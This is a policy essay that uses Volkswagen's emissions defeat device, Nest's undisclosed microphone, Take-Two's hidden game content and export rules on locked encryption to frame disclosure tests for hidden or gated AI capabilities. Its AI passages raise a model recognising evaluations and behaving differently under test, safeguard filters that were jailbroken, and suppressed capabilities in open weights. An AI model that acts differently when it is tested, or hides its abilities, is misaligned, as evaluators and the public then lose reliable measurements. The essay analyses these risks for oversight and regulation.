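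Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with hidden software that cheated emissions tests. According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, its engineers wrote the software to recognise the official test from its published driving pattern. The car met the limit for nitrogen oxides during the test, but on the road the software cut back the emission controls and the car emitted up to 40 times the limit. The company lied to regulators about the software's existence. In 2014 it made the software better at recognising a test, partly by checking the steering wheel angle, and installed the new version in existing cars through an update that it described as a fix for durability and emissions problems.

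In March 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published a study showing that some Volkswagen cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. Regulators then questioned the company for more than 18 months, while its employees blamed innocent technical faults. In September 2015, the EPA formally accused Volkswagen of violating the Clean Air Act. Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reports that the agency also told carmakers it would add checks designed to look for defeat devices. The settlement that followed required Volkswagen to test its cars in use with the same kind of portable equipment that had exposed the excess pollution.

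An AI developer could keep a similar list of every component that detects a particular kind of request, user or situation and then changes the product's safeguards or the quality of its answers. The list would include safeguard classifiers, fallbacks and stricter refusals for users the company has flagged. It would also have included Fable 5's silent limit on AI development. For each component, the developer would state what it detects, what it changes and why, all of which its engineers already know.

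AI has no equivalent of the official emissions test. The EPA sets both the driving pattern and the limit, while AI developers still choose most of their own tests and decide what the scores mean, so it is often unclear which measurement a hidden component would distort. The legal definition would also be too broad if a regulator applied it literally to a neural network, because every part of the network responds to its input. The list would have to include only what the developer deliberately added.

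That limit leaves out a serious case, because a model may learn to recognise when it is being tested without anyone having designed it to. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software and could have declared it, but an AI developer can't declare a behaviour it doesn't know about. It can only report what it found when it compared the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use.

The Volkswagen case also shows that a mandatory list can do little against a company prepared to lie. An evaluator could run the AI equivalent of a road test by opening ordinary customer accounts without identifying itself, repeating the developer's published tests, and comparing the scores. SecureBio could not do this with GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's release because it depended on the versions OpenAI supplied. Tests through customer accounts would reveal a filter or hidden instruction that treats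 customers differently from official testers, but not an ability that is blocked for both.

### A microphone in a home alarm

The original Google Store listing for Google's Nest Secure alarm mentioned motion, proximity and tamper detection but not the microphone inside, according to 9to5Google. Google announced on 4 February 2019 that owners could now use the alarm to talk to Google Assistant. The Daily Herald's *Google forgot to notify customers it put microphones in Nest security systems* reports that the alarm had been on sale for 18 months by then, and that customers had not known it could pick up sound. After the update, owners could turn the microphone on with a switch in the Nest app.

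Google told reporters that the microphone "was never intended to be a secret" and that leaving it out of the specifications was an error. Meyer (2019), in *Google Admits ‘Error’ After It Forgot to Tell Nest Secure Users*, quotes the company as saying that the microphone had never been on and was included for future features, such as detecting broken glass. This is a plausible reason to put a microphone in a burglar alarm, but customers had no easy way to confirm that it had always been off. Some might have objected to even an inactive microphone. Meyer points out that researchers had found a way to turn Amazon's Alexa into a spying device, so someone other than the owner or manufacturer may be able to switch a microphone on.

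Google corrected the product page on Nest's website. The privacy group EPIC asked the FTC to try to make Google sell Nest, according to Fortune's *Privacy Group to FTC Divest Google of Nest Over Hidden Mic* (2019).

People were upset because they had no reason to expect a microphone in the alarm they had bought. The FTC had used similar reasoning against Take-Two 13 years earlier. The company had advertised the game's M rating without telling buyers that the disc also held unrated material that could change the rating, and later did. Although the ESRB's published requirements had not called for disclosure, the FTC argued that the omission was deceptive because many buyers, particularly parents, would have wanted to know about the material.

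Take-Two settled, so no court ruled on the argument. It paid no fine, but agreed not to misrepresent ratings and to set up a system for reviewing the games it submits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Take-Two Says FTC Approves Settlement* (2006). The case suggests that an AI developer could comply with every reporting law and still deceive its customers if it advertises a product but omits a hidden function that would have changed their minds.

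This test works well for functions that watch people or act without being asked. Someone who buys camera glasses expects them to take pictures, but probably doesn't expect the app to already contain the parts of a system for identifying strangers. A programmer who installs a coding agent that waits for instructions would not expect it to start work overnight.

A test based on what users expect is harder to apply to a model's general abilities, because people have no settled idea of what a chatbot can do. A teacher who uses a coding model to plan lessons might be astonished that it can write exploits, which would not surprise a security engineer. A developer could also add a line to its terms of service saying that features may change at any time, so that on paper no activation would be unexpected. The test is useful only if it depends on what ordinary users understand about the product, regardless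 of the terms they have accepted.

Disclosing a disabled function in the product's specifications also does nothing for people who aren't customers. Guests in a house with a Nest alarm and people walking past someone in Meta's glasses never saw the specifications.

### Encryption that stays locked until someone buys a key

The United States controls exports of products with strong encryption, and some manufacturers sell equipment with the encryption built in but locked. For example, a network router's encryption may start working only after the customer installs a licence key. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers these controls, explains in *Cryptographic Activation* that the main entry for encryption products, 5A002.a, covers such a router only after the customer activates the encryption.

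The manufacturer must have built the lock's activation mechanism, and each activation must work for only one item or one customer. Licence keys based on serial numbers and digitally signed certificates both qualify. If the mechanism is not secure, the entry covers the router even before the encryption is activated. The control list (unofficial copy at cur.at) also covers items designed to activate encryption in this way, so a company can't avoid the controls by exporting the router and the key separately.

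This rule determines when export controls begin, not what the manufacturer must tell its customers, and a company that wants to sell keys to a locked feature has an incentive to advertise it. The rule is still a useful precedent because the law can treat two routers with the same encryption differently, depending on how well the manufacturer has locked it.

Gated capabilities are the closest match in AI. When Anthropic gives a vetted organisation access to Mythos, the permission applies to that customer alone, much as a licence key does. A regulator could ask more of developers whose gates are less secure. In June, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after researchers got past its filters. That was roughly consistent with this idea, although there is no sign that officials had the encryption rules in mind.

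But filters rarely fail completely, as a broken lock does. The UK AI Security Institute found with Fable 5 that a jailbreak may work for single questions but not reliably for a long attack. A regulator would have to decide how much resistance counts as secure, and revise that decision whenever someone invents a better jailbreak. The test is much simpler to apply to open weights, because the developer has no key to control.

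A deeper problem is that the rule assumes the manufacturer can be trusted. This makes sense for export controls, because the government is worried about foreign customers who might use the encryption, but less sense when customers are worried about the manufacturer. Meta controlled the switch for NameTag, and Anthropic controls the one for autoDream. Under the export rule's logic, both features would count as safely locked if outsiders couldn't activate them. But for someone whose phone or computer holds the code, one of the main things to know is that the company alone controls the switch.

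### One capability, four answers

The four tests often disagree about the same capability.

| Capability | Is it in the product? | Does it affect a safety measurement? | Would it surprise users? | Is it securely locked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's image generator in 2024 | Yes, perhaps unfinished | No | Not those who read the launch announcement | Yes, on OpenAI's servers |
| autoDream, installed but switched off | Probably | Probably not | Probably, because it works unattended | Anthropic controls the switch |
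| The hacking ability behind Fable 5's filters | Yes | Yes, because the filters hide it | Some of them, although Anthropic announced it | Partly |
| Biology knowledge suppressed in an open-weight model | Unknown until someone tries to recover it | Yes, because suppression lowers the score | Probably | No |

A presence test alone would require OpenAI to report a low-risk image generator it had already announced. A measurement test alone would miss autoDream, and the export rule would give Anthropic no reason to tell customers about it. An expectation test might let a developer stop reporting a dangerous ability once it was common knowledge that AI models can hack.

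Each test suits some decisions better than others. The presence test works for installed program features, which a developer can count. The effect on a measurement matters most to people who rely on published scores. Expectation is a good guide to when users need a notice. The strength of the lock helps determine how urgently a regulator should examine a dangerous ability and how much detail is safe to publish.

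The ESRB and the EPA also avoid relying on the public to read long lists. Publishers send the ESRB their scripts, footage and details of unplayable content, while parents see a letter and a few words on the box. Carmakers send the EPA their lists of devices, and drivers need to know only that the car has a certificate. This works because someone other than the manufacturer reads the full list and can act on it. When the ESRB withdrew a rating, shops stopped selling the game. A system card can contain as much detail as a carmaker's application, but the developer usually also writes the summary and decides whether the product is fit to release.
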